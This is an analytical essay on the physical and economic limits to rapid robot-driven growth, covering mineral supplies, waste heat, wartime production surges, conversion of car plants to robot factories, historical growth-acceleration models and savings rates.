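Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots before raw materials do. In a version of their note on another site, Forethought argues that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people became more efficient, found substitutes or mined better. A reader objected that for most of history people lived at the Malthusian limit, where population grew until food ran short. The objection is fair for the distant past, and the more recent record covers much smaller and slower growth than a 500-fold expansion.

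For the first few doublings, the evidence supports Davidson and Hadshar. Binder writes that there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and that mining is only about 1% of the fastest-growing economy's output. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, mining a tonne of iron would take 1.4 times as much capital as now, and a tonne of copper 3.3 times as much.

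Copper gets harder to extract beyond that. Miners now dig ore with about 0.5% copper, down from about 2% in 1900. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms no longer form separate grains that a mill can sort out, and the energy needed to extract them probably rises 100- to 1,000-fold. Aluminium could take over most of copper's electrical uses. It conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, so an aluminium wire has to be thicker to carry the same current, but it still weighs half as much. Aluminium is also abundant, making up about 8% of the crust. Gold and silver have fewer substitutes in electronics. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that producing today's amounts of them from common rock would cost more than the entire economy's output.

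Binder also lists how much material his solar power system would require at different sizes. Reserves are deposits that miners could profitably work today, while resources also include poorer known deposits. All amounts are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | For 100 terawatts | For 1,000 terawatts | For 6,000 terawatts (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | at most 0.19 | unknown |
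| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | unknown |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

Caesium and iodine run short first, at around five times today's energy use. Neither shortage is likely to stop growth, because engineers could probably design a perovskite without caesium and extract iodine from seawater. Binder expects copper to become a problem only once panels cover most of the land, but his own table shows known copper resources running out at about 1,700 terawatts, when panels would cover less than a third of the land. Further growth would then depend on finding new deposits or replacing more of the copper with aluminium.

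The robots would need more metal than the panels would. If each of the 10^14 humanoids contained 20 kg of steel and 1 kg of copper, they would need 2 trillion tonnes of steel, nearly eight times the iron in the table's resources column, and 100 billion tonnes of copper, more than 60 times known resources. At 60 kg each, they would also weigh several times as much as everything people have ever built. Making that many would require robots that were much smaller or made almost entirely of common elements such as aluminium, silicon and carbon.

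### How much heat can Earth shed?

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which Earth has to radiate into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put today's waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect that people have caused. A planet radiates more as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so they calculate the warming as

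ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the temperature without waste heat, about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the share of it that Earth reflects, about 0.3. If all the energy came from nuclear power or fuels, the formula gives these results:

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Warming from waste heat alone |
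|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 1 °C |
| 500-fold | 9 | 6 °C |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 11 °C |
| 10,000-fold | 13.3 | 80 °C |

The real warming would probably be greater than the formula predicts. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula against a climate simulation of industrial regions, the formula gave 0.36 °C and the simulation gave 0.44–0.54 °C. If world energy use grew 10,000-fold, Davidson and Hadshar's upper figure for how much further it could grow, it would therefore make Earth uninhabitable unless the energy came from sunlight.

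Solar power also adds heat, because panels are darker than most of the ground they cover, so Earth reflects less sunlight. Only this additional absorbed light counts as extra heat, since the rest would have warmed Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate the extra heat for panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. If such panels reflect 10% of the light, the extra heat is about 22% of the power they produce. Real panels convert about a fifth of the light, so they have to cover five times the area, and the extra heat is then about as large as the power they produce. At 10^16 watts, solar power could warm Earth by about 6 °C too. The effect would be largest over bright deserts and very small over dark ocean, so planners could reduce it by choosing where to put the panels.

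Waste heat would become intolerable for people long before it stopped machines from working. *The Kelvin Limit* (Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, 2026) calculates that waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year. Reaching that temperature would take a roughly 22,000-fold increase in energy use, or 14 doublings, so an economy that doubled yearly would get there in 14 years. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a limit of about 11,000-fold, one doubling earlier.

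### Would growth last long enough?

Suppose energy use rises in step with industry and can double nine times, to 10^16 watts. Starting from a doubling time of one year, the growth rate would have to rise 23-fold to reach the 16-day doubling time of Binder's design. To do so within nine doublings, it would have to double with every two doublings of the stock. Past research suggests that each doubling of the growth rate would take four or five doublings of the stock, which would bring the doubling time down to between 11 and 15 weeks when energy use reached its limit. An economy that learned at this usual pace would therefore reach Earth's energy limit before it grew as fast as physics allows.

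Industry could still reach these limits if a better design came early. Binder's power system needs decades of engineering advances at today's pace, but AI researchers might produce those while industry was still small. The new system would also have room for more doublings than the whole economy because it would start from almost nothing. A first solar field of 1 gigawatt could double 23 times before it reached 10^16 watts, which would take about a year at 16 days per doubling. The whole economy, starting from its present size, would get there in less than five months at that rate. Growth on Earth would then have to slow, although industry in space would have far more sunlight and its waste heat wouldn't warm the planet.

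## What do past production surges show?

In the fastest wartime surges, output of a complex product doubled every five to nine months, much longer than the few weeks that might be physically possible. Robot output could plausibly grow at the wartime rate if demand suddenly jumped. But these surges are weak evidence about how fast a whole economy could copy itself, because each one drew workers, materials and machines from other industries.

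### Six wartime surges

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a product, and compared its yearly growth before and after. The doubling times in this table follow from their growth figures:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 3 years | 8 months |
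| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | – | 5.5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | – | 16 months |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

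Synthetic rubber had one of the shortest doubling times, but it started from almost nothing. Even with huge government funding, the industry took four years to build.

The figure of 32% annual growth for FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, is probably too low. Denain and Rivière write that production for the war in Ukraine grew from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. That couldn't have happened within a few years at 32% a year. Their trend for all the world's drones is 29% a year, so the 32% probably describes a much wider market. Ukraine's own output must have grown much faster. That was possible partly because workshops can assemble small drones without a purpose-built factory, which is not true of most robots.

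All six cases are on the list because demand jumped and production followed. A list of every wartime programme, including those that fell far short of their targets, would probably have a lower average.

### Applying wartime growth to robots

Denain and Rivière divide yearly growth after each shock by yearly growth before it. In the cases they find most comparable to robots, this ratio is between 1.4 and 2.2. They multiply the current growth of each type of robot by this ratio. Output of quadrupeds, for example, grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold. They give the resulting doubling time as five to eight months. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones they give 10 to 16 months, although recalculating from their trends gives a wider range of 8 to 20 months.

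The projection for humanoids starts from 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027, with output doubling every nine months. Three years of wartime acceleration would bring output to 10–30 million a year. More of this growth comes from the existing trend than from the acceleration, since the trend alone would multiply output by 16 in three years. To reach the top of the range, output would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year, faster than in any of the six cases.

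Their separate estimates from factory building times and supplies of parts are lower for every type of robot:

| Type of robot | Yearly output by the end of 2030, from wartime growth | Yearly output by the end of 2030, from factories and parts |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
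| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

The lower estimates are the better guide to the first few years, because they account for specific shortages, such as the one in precision gears. The wartime factor is an average over very different products, and using it means assuming that an industry already growing fast can speed up by as large a factor as one that is barely growing.

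Denain and Rivière are unsure whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production did in the wartime cases. A robot that could replace most manual workers might attract far more money than any weapon did, but a government at war can order whole industries to change what they make.

### Where the extra aircraft came from

US factories made 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. That is a 105-fold increase, or a doubling every nine months. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission puts total 1939 output, including civilian aircraft, at just under 6,000 planes, so total output rose only about 16-fold, doubling every 15 months. Some of the surge in warplanes therefore came from factories switching from civilian models.

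Total output doubled each year from 1940 to 1942, but the next doubling took about two years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) used monthly reports that aircraft plants sent to the military to estimate how much of their growth came from better methods. Between January 1942 and the peak of production, the number of planes built rose 3.5-fold, while hours worked and factory floor space each rose about 2.5-fold. Output from the same labour and space therefore rose only about 1.4-fold. Of the 1.8 doublings in output, 1.3 came from adding labour and floor space and 0.5 from using them better.

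Productivity rose much more if output is measured by weight instead of number of planes, because the planes were getting bigger. By weight, it rose roughly 250%, enough to account for at least half of the growth. The true gain is probably between the two measures, since a bomber twice as heavy as a fighter takes more work to build, but usually less than twice as much.

Longer hours helped mainly at the start. In peacetime, a typical aircraft plant used about 35% of its capacity, where 100% would mean running fully staffed day and night. This rose to 52% by the end of 1942, enough to raise output from the same buildings by about half. Utilization then fell while output kept rising, so longer shifts can't explain the later growth. Automated factories could get a larger one-time gain from running around the clock.

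Much of the improvement in methods came from copying the car industry. Before the war, skilled workers built planes largely by hand. During the war, manufacturers standardised parts, arranged machines along production lines and hired managers from carmakers. By its end, nearly half the plants had adopted some form of mass production. Manufacturers also moved work to smaller feeder plants, whose share of the labour in a typical plane rose from 10% to 30%. If the floor-space figures leave out these feeder plants, they overstate how much the industry improved its use of buildings.

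This was a large one-time gain for an industry that had fallen behind. AI might produce similar gains wherever factories still use outdated methods, but an industry that already uses the best known methods can't improve by copying others.

### Did practice make the factories faster?

Wartime production is a more direct test of experience curves than peacetime data, but a simple comparison of plants can still mislead. The military gave large orders to plants it expected to deliver, so a plant might have gained more experience because it was productive, rather than become productive through experience. Ilzetzki finds that plants with the most experience were already more productive in the preceding year.

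He avoids this problem by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, for example, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to how well each plant was run. A 1% increase in orders raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If that held for much larger increases, productivity would double after about three doublings of output. This is in the middle of the range that Davidson and Hadshar assume for automated factories.

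However, learning from experience may explain only part of this result. Once Ilzetzki accounts for a plant's current output, the effect of its past output fades quickly. The two rose together, so he can't fully separate them, but the pressure to deliver seems to have been important. Plants that were already close to capacity had 60–100% larger productivity gains from the same increase in orders. Their managers had the most reason to reorganise, because they couldn't simply add another shift. Across US military products, experience accounts for only about half of the wartime fall in costs, and improvement over time for the rest.

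Economists have long used the Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing. US yards built large numbers of these simple cargo ships to a standard design, and the labour needed for each one fell rapidly. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records to find out how much equipment the yards had added. Including this equipment changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. As Ilzetzki describes the result, much of the rise in output per worker came from giving each worker more capital. Extra cranes that only save labour would do little to shorten the doubling time of a fully automated economy.

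Thompson also finds that the yards achieved part of their productivity gain by sacrificing quality. That could be a reasonable trade for a wartime cargo ship, much like Binder's case for cheap equipment that wears out sooner. It would be riskier for machines that make other machines, because an inaccurate lathe passes its errors on to every part it cuts.

### Surges within an existing economy

From 1938 to 1943, while warplane output was doubling every nine months, US manufacturing as a whole roughly tripled, a doubling time of a little over three years. Even that rate overstates how fast manufacturing could expand, because 1938 was a recession year with many idle plants. Warplane production could grow much faster because it started as a tiny industry in a large economy that already had steel mills, power stations and carmakers.

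This kind of growth is soon limited by the size of the economy, and robot production would face the same limit. According to Ilzetzki, aircraft purchases peaked at 10% of the pre-war US economy, so three more doublings would have taken 80% of it. To grow further, the country would have had to expand everything that supplied the aircraft industry, which takes much longer.

Labour shortages also held back wartime factories, a limit that automated factories would avoid. US makers of airframes (the bodies of planes) employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 three years later, and finding enough workers eventually became their main problem. Many of the new workers had never been in a factory before. Workers in a typical plant missed 5–9% of working hours in 1943, and in some months nearly 6% of workers quit. Robots could copy skills from one plant to the next, and would add to the workforce as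 production grew. Once there were many capable robots, production could therefore double faster than it did in wartime.

Aircraft makers also took little financial risk. The government paid for most of the new plants and usually reimbursed manufacturers' costs and paid them a fixed fee. Private robot makers would have to bear that risk, although this would be easier if robots earned back their price within months.

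Growth stopped when the government no longer needed the planes. Output peaked at more than 9,000 planes in March 1944, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that by that spring factories were building more than the military could use. Air & Space's *This hastily constructed plant produced 6,608 bombers during World War II* reports that a Kansas City plant stopped making bombers on August 17, 1945, and had no aircraft workers left by November. General Motors moved in on December 1 and produced its first car there the following June.

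Peacetime surges can end the same way. Manufacturers shipped about 120 million smartphones in 2007 and about a billion in 2013, so output doubled roughly every two years. Yearly shipments then levelled off below 1.5 billion, because most people who could afford a smartphone already had one and replaced it only every few years. Solar panel output doubled more slowly, about every three years, but kept growing for decades as lower prices brought in new buyers.

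Demand for robots could last longer than demand for bombers or phones, because robots can help build more factories. A robot that works in a steel mill, for example, adds to the supply of steel for new robots. None of these historical products could help make more of themselves on a large scale, so past surges don't show how fast production would grow if robots did.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

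The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates how many robots the world could make if it converted its car factories, as the United States did in the war. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, they weigh 135 billion kg. A robot weighs about 80 kg, and Todd assumes that converted plants would be half as efficient per kilogram:

135 billion × 0.5 / 80 = about 840 million robots a year

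He rounds this to a billion robots a year and suggests that factories could reach that rate in perhaps under five years. If each robot lasted three years, as he assumes, factories could maintain a stock of about three billion.

An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot, according to Denain and Rivière, who expect robot plants to make about 0.09 humanoids in the same space. At that rate, converting every car plant would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. The estimates differ because Todd assumes that a plant's capacity depends on the weight of what it makes, and a car weighs almost 20 times as much as a robot. Weight is probably the worse guide, since a humanoid has many more motors and joints to assemble than a car. But the floor-space estimate relies on one company's production target, and robot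 makers may learn to use their space better.

Past conversions suggest that much of the existing equipment would be of little use. When Ford began making aircraft engines, it had to build about 90% of the tools it needed from scratch. Its huge new bomber plant at Willow Run produced almost nothing for its first two years, although Ford knew more about mass production than any aircraft maker.

Todd's five-year estimate would also require faster growth than any of the wartime cases. Production would have to double every 3.6 months to go from 10,000 robots a year, his figure for current output, to a billion. In the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs...*, one reader thought this was possible because early wartime aircraft production had grown about tenfold in one to two years. Todd replied that tenfold growth every year for five years was more than the wartime factories had achieved.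 His estimate needs a hundred-thousandfold increase in five years, compared with about a hundredfold for warplanes. Even reaching 80 million robots a year in that time would require production to double every four and a half months, slightly faster than US tank production did.

Other readers questioned the inputs. One pointed out that people would still want cars. Todd answered that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots, and that halving the total hardly matters for a rough estimate. Another thought that robot parts need about twice as much processing per kilogram as car parts, and Todd agreed that he should have included this.

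Todd also passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which looks too high. Denain and Rivière put world battery output at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That would give each of a billion robots 2 kilowatt-hours, enough to run for nearly seven hours at the 0.3 kilowatts Todd assumes. The robots would need about as many batteries as the world makes now, which is still a serious problem if carmakers and power companies want batteries too.

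In the most sceptical reply to Todd's article, a reader argued that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a region, and a shortage of one part can stop the line. The reader also thought that robots with many precise joints were more like surgical robots or chip-making equipment than like cars, and would take 20 years to get from the laboratory to mass production. Denain and Rivière's survey of parts supports the concern about suppliers but not the comparison with chip-making equipment, because it finds that robot gears need much less precision.

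Without converted car plants, Todd expects a much slower expansion. Tesla's car production more than doubled in many individual years, but at one doubling a year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. The debate between Cotra and Lee includes a similar estimate of 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Even that would be fast by historical standards. Starting from 1,000 robots, the number would have to double every 6 to 14 months for the whole period, and no wartime surge lasted nearly that long.

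Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make robot production expand two to ten times faster than in past production surges. A reader in the discussion guessed that output could reach a billion robots a year within about a year of such AI appearing, which would mean doubling about every three weeks. Refitting a single car plant now takes 6 to 10 months, but manufacturers could convert many plants at the same time, so a huge jump within a year or two is easier to imagine than steady three-week doublings. Todd expects growth to be slower once all the suitable plants have switched, because manufacturers would need new factories, though by then robots could be building them day and night.

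## Has growth itself sped up before?

The growth of the world economy has sped up greatly over thousands of years. According to data in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. Because these figures cover the whole world economy, the acceleration can't have come from drawing workers and materials away from other industries, as a wartime surge in aircraft production can.

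Economists disagree about whether this acceleration came in a few jumps, with steady growth in between, or was continuous, because a larger economy had more people to think of improvements. If growth speeds up in jumps, automation might shorten the doubling time a lot once and then no further, but if growth itself leads to faster growth, the doubling time could keep getting shorter.

### A few jumps

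The economist Robin Hanson argues that growth has sped up in jumps. His 1998 paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, starts from 54 estimates of world output spanning two million years. Most come from Brad DeLong, who derived them from population figures. This is possible because most people lived close to subsistence until recently, so total output rose and fell with population.

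In Hanson's simplest model, world output is a sum of several economies, each growing at its own constant rate. A new economy with a short doubling time starts out negligible and eventually makes up most of the total. His preferred version combines the old economy x and the new economy y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. A higher *a* makes the changeover sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimates that *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hunting and farming competed for the same land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other.

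| Mode of growth | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Each growth mode doubled output roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If another mode followed with a similar speed-up, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

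That forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. It took about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote, which he attributed to the change to industry still being under way. But output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so growth has not moved towards his figure. His simple sum fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. It needs four modes, including one between farming and modern industry with a doubling time of 58 years, so some of its jumps in growth are much smaller. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

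The simple sum also did better when Hanson tested both models on data up to 1900. It predicted 35-fold growth over the following century, his preferred model predicted 22-fold, and actual growth was 37-fold. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, Hanson writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode with a doubling time of days.

In this model, as with Binder's planner, total growth speeds up only because a fast-growing part of the economy becomes most of it. No single mode accelerates. Hanson finds a hint of such a part in science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. Automated industry could also begin as a small, fast-growing part of the economy. A commenter on Garfinkel (2020), *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, calculated that an automated sector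 doubling every one to two years would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth once it made up a tenth of the economy.

### More people, more ideas

The continuous explanation comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. His model combines two assumptions:

- Technology determines how many people the land can feed, and population quickly grows to that limit.
- Each person is equally likely to invent something, and everyone can use the invention. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast.

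If p is the population and c is a constant, these assumptions give

p′/p = c × p

The growth rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so n in the feedback model is 1 and each doubling takes half as long as the last. In Kremer's long-run averages, the population's doubling time fell from more than 95,000 years before 10,000 BC to about 1,900 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and to about 950 years between the year 1 and 1600. By the 1960s it was 34 years.

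Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and bone needles, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of five regions ranking in the same order by technology as by size through luck alone is 1 in 120. But Davidson points out that size may not be the reason, since Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

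In a post for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman describes fitting a similar model to world output since 10,000 BC, allowing for random shocks such as plagues and wars. In the discussion of Garfinkel's article, he puts the exponent that links growth to output at about 0.55, which means the growth rate would double after every 1.8 doublings of output. That is a much stronger feedback than modern research implies, where the growth rate would take four or five doublings of output to double. If the trend continued, output would most likely become infinite around 2047.

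The model fits the whole period well, but it underestimates growth during industrialisation and overestimates it since 1990. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of his simulations. Growth was again surprisingly fast up to 1870 and 1913, which suggests that industrialisation was more than a continuation of the old trend.

### Why the acceleration stopped

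In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot extended the population trend in *Doomsday* and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, as the biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The formula matched actual population until the 1990s, according to Shendruk (2026), *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The formula implied that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so the doubling time has risen from 33 years to more than 60.

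Kremer's fuller model explains why. There is a limit to how fast people can have children, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person starts to rise. Parents with higher incomes then have fewer children, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend longer in education. The feedback from people to ideas therefore ended once it was strong enough to raise incomes. Davidson dates the change in developed countries to about 1880. More output had until then led to more people, who had more ideas, but since then it has mostly made people richer. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by a steady 2% a year, because a growing number of researchers has only just made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

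Part of the earlier acceleration also had little to do with new ideas coming from a larger population. When a society becomes richer and healthier, death rates fall before birth rates do, so its population grows very quickly for a while. No society has gone through this more than once, according to the history blog ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025). The fastest population growth on record, in the 1960s, came from this one-time change.

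A richer economy can build more robots, and if AI can also do research, more output again leads to more ideas. Davidson's main argument is that growth should then accelerate, as it did before 1880. Robots could also multiply much faster than people. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, Clancy and Besiroglu put the biological limit on population growth at a mid-single-digit percentage a year. At 5% a year, a population takes 14 years to double, while automated industry with today's designs would take one to two years.

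This argument is about the direction of change and not its speed, which depends on the returns to research.

### How much can ancient data show?

Garfinkel found very little evidence from before the Industrial Revolution that growth accelerated continuously. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He thinks a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well.

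The older evidence depends heavily on uncertain population estimates, such as the one for the year 1. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million people, population doubled about every 1,850 years in the ten millennia before that date and every 1,140 years in the fifteen centuries after, so growth clearly sped up. If the true number was 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed. A commenter who otherwise defended the continuous view accepted that errors of this size are plausible.

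The evidence for acceleration is stronger in the centuries with better data. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) re-examined population data back to 10,000 BC and found that growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 1,440 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The same commenter argued that three separate exponentials fit the period after 1500 badly, and that a model with more adjustable numbers should fit better even if it is wrong. Roodman replied that acceleration may well come in episodes, and that the data are too poor for sophisticated statistics to settle the question.

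Kremer's own equations also leave room for doubt. He puts land's share of production in early economies at up to a third. At a share of one third, if ideas had become harder to find as quickly as they do in the modern US economy (a β/λ of 3), the effect of a growing population would have been exactly cancelled and growth would never have accelerated. His model therefore produces acceleration at that share only if ideas became harder to find more slowly in the past. Garfinkel similarly found that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data.

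Forecasts based on jumps have a different weakness. Hanson predicts the size of a third transition between economies from only two earlier ones, which had different causes. Farming gave people a new source of food, while industrialisation brought machines, fossil fuels and organised science. Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the debate with Besiroglu, adds that economists don't usually attribute past accelerations to a sudden increase in available intelligence. The growth rate has risen at least tenfold before, but past jumps are a poor guide to how far or how fast it would rise with robots.

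### Machine tools that made better machine tools

Machine tools are an early example of machines helping to make better machines. In the screw-cutting lathes that Henry Maudslay built in London around 1800, a long screw moved the cutting tool along the metal, so the lathe copied any error in that screw into the new screws it cut. Toolmakers corrected the errors by hand and put the improved screw into the next lathe, which could cut more accurate screws.

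They could make a tool more accurate than any they already had. For example, a worker can make a flat plate by making three and scraping down their high spots until every pair fits together in any position. All three can fit each other this way only if they are flat. The third plate is needed because two can also fit if one bulges and the other is hollow.

This feedback made machine tools much more accurate, but how much it shortened doubling times is unclear because there are few records of how many machine tools existed in the period. British industry grew faster as machine tools spread, though steam power and new textile machines also contributed. Carl Feynman dates the main gains in precision to between 1750 and 1840, so the process took about 90 years even though each generation of tools helped make the next.

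It didn't run faster partly because each new lathe needed a skilled worker and a buyer, and the improved tools couldn't supply either. Greater accuracy also helps less once parts fit together reliably, and it doesn't by itself reduce the time or metal needed to build a lathe. Manufacturers later used better machinery largely to save labour, which helps explain why the self-reproduction rate of US industry fell after 1947.

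### Computers that helped design better chips

Chips offer a clearer test, because the feedback is strong and the records are good. Engineers use computers to lay out circuits, simulate them and check them for errors, so each generation of chips helps to design the next. If that were enough to accelerate progress, doubling times should have become shorter.

The growth rate of transistor counts on chips has not sped up. The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for decades, as The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* notes, and density has doubled about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that progress kept this pace only because research effort rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s.

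The feedback would have been much stronger if computers had done all the research, so that each doubling of density also doubled the research effort. With a β of 0.2 for chips and an initial doubling time of two years, the research model would then reach infinite growth in less than four years. Research effort actually rose by only about 7% a year, because chip companies still needed people, laboratories and factories for the parts of the work that computers couldn't do.

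Clancy describes how progress can stay steady while machines take over more of the work. Suppose research consists of many necessary tasks. Each year machines take over 1% of them, and the people who did those tasks move to the rest. If every remaining task also becomes 1% harder, the extra people offset the added difficulty. Even if machines suddenly became able to do half the tasks instantly, progress would only double in speed, and only if everyone who had done those tasks could retrain for the others.

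Besiroglu replies that past inventions automated small parts of production one at a time, while AI could take over many tasks at once. He still agrees with Clancy that explosive growth probably requires automation to speed up or become complete. The history of chips is therefore good evidence that partial automation doesn't necessarily shorten doubling times, but it doesn't show what would happen if machines did all the research and built the factories.

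### East Asian catch-up growth

In East Asia, whole economies grew much faster than the leading ones ever had. South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and China all had periods of growth at around 10% a year, which doubles an economy in a little over seven years. At 2% growth, doubling takes 35 years, almost five times as long. All four invested heavily, moved workers from farms into factories and adopted methods that richer countries had already developed.

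Doubling times became much shorter when this growth took off, but they didn't keep shortening. Growth stayed high for a few decades, then slowed as these economies approached the methods and incomes of richer countries. As Roodman notes, there is "only so much catching up to do". A country can copy a modern steel mill much faster than engineers can invent a better one, but once its mills are modern, further improvement depends on new inventions. Adding machinery also helps less once there are too few workers to run it, a limit that robots would remove.

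East Asian growth is the best evidence here that an entire economy, including its power stations, roads and housing, can double within a decade. Automated industry would have to double four to seven times as fast to match the estimated doubling time of one to two years.

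## Would people and institutions let growth run that fast?

People would probably slow an industrial explosion, but they would find it hard to prevent one everywhere. If they consumed about half of what the machines made, output would double in a little over two years instead of 1.2. A few tasks that still needed human workers would slow the first doublings only a little. Legal limits on new factories and power stations could slow growth much more, but only if all the major powers kept to them.

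### Saving and consumption

Binder's maximum growth rates assume that an economy reinvests everything it makes. To allow for consumption, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the Ramsey model, a standard way to work out how much people should save if they care about both the present and the future. If r is the growth rate with full reinvestment, the model gives

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the discount rate, or how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait. η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When someone's income doubles, an extra dollar benefits them half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. A higher η therefore gives people less reason to save for a future in which they will be richer.

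Binder's published results fit a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. With these values, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, and the economy reinvests about 54% of what it makes after replacing worn-out equipment. Suppose people could consume 100 units a year indefinitely if they reinvested nothing. Reinvesting 54% would cut their consumption to 46 units at first, but it would pass 100 after about two and a half years and be more than 200 after five.

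Other values of ρ and η give these doubling times, starting from the same 0.59:

| | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 1.2 years | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| η = 1.5 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 3.6 years |
| η = 2 | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.8 years |

Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. The discount rate is harder to predict, because people who fear a war or another catastrophe might prefer to consume now. Even in the slowest case in the table, the economy would grow about 16% a year, compared with the roughly 10% that China and other East Asian economies reached during their catch-up growth.

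The model may also overstate how much people would save, because it treats all output as a single good. In a 2026 discussion with Patel, Trammell pointed out that robots would become cheaper relative to anything that only people can provide. Suppose a robot is worth 200 concert tickets and builds one copy of itself in a year. If robots then sell for 110 tickets each, the owner has twice as many robots but can buy only 10% more tickets. Someone who mainly wants live music would therefore gain much less by saving than someone who wants a house.

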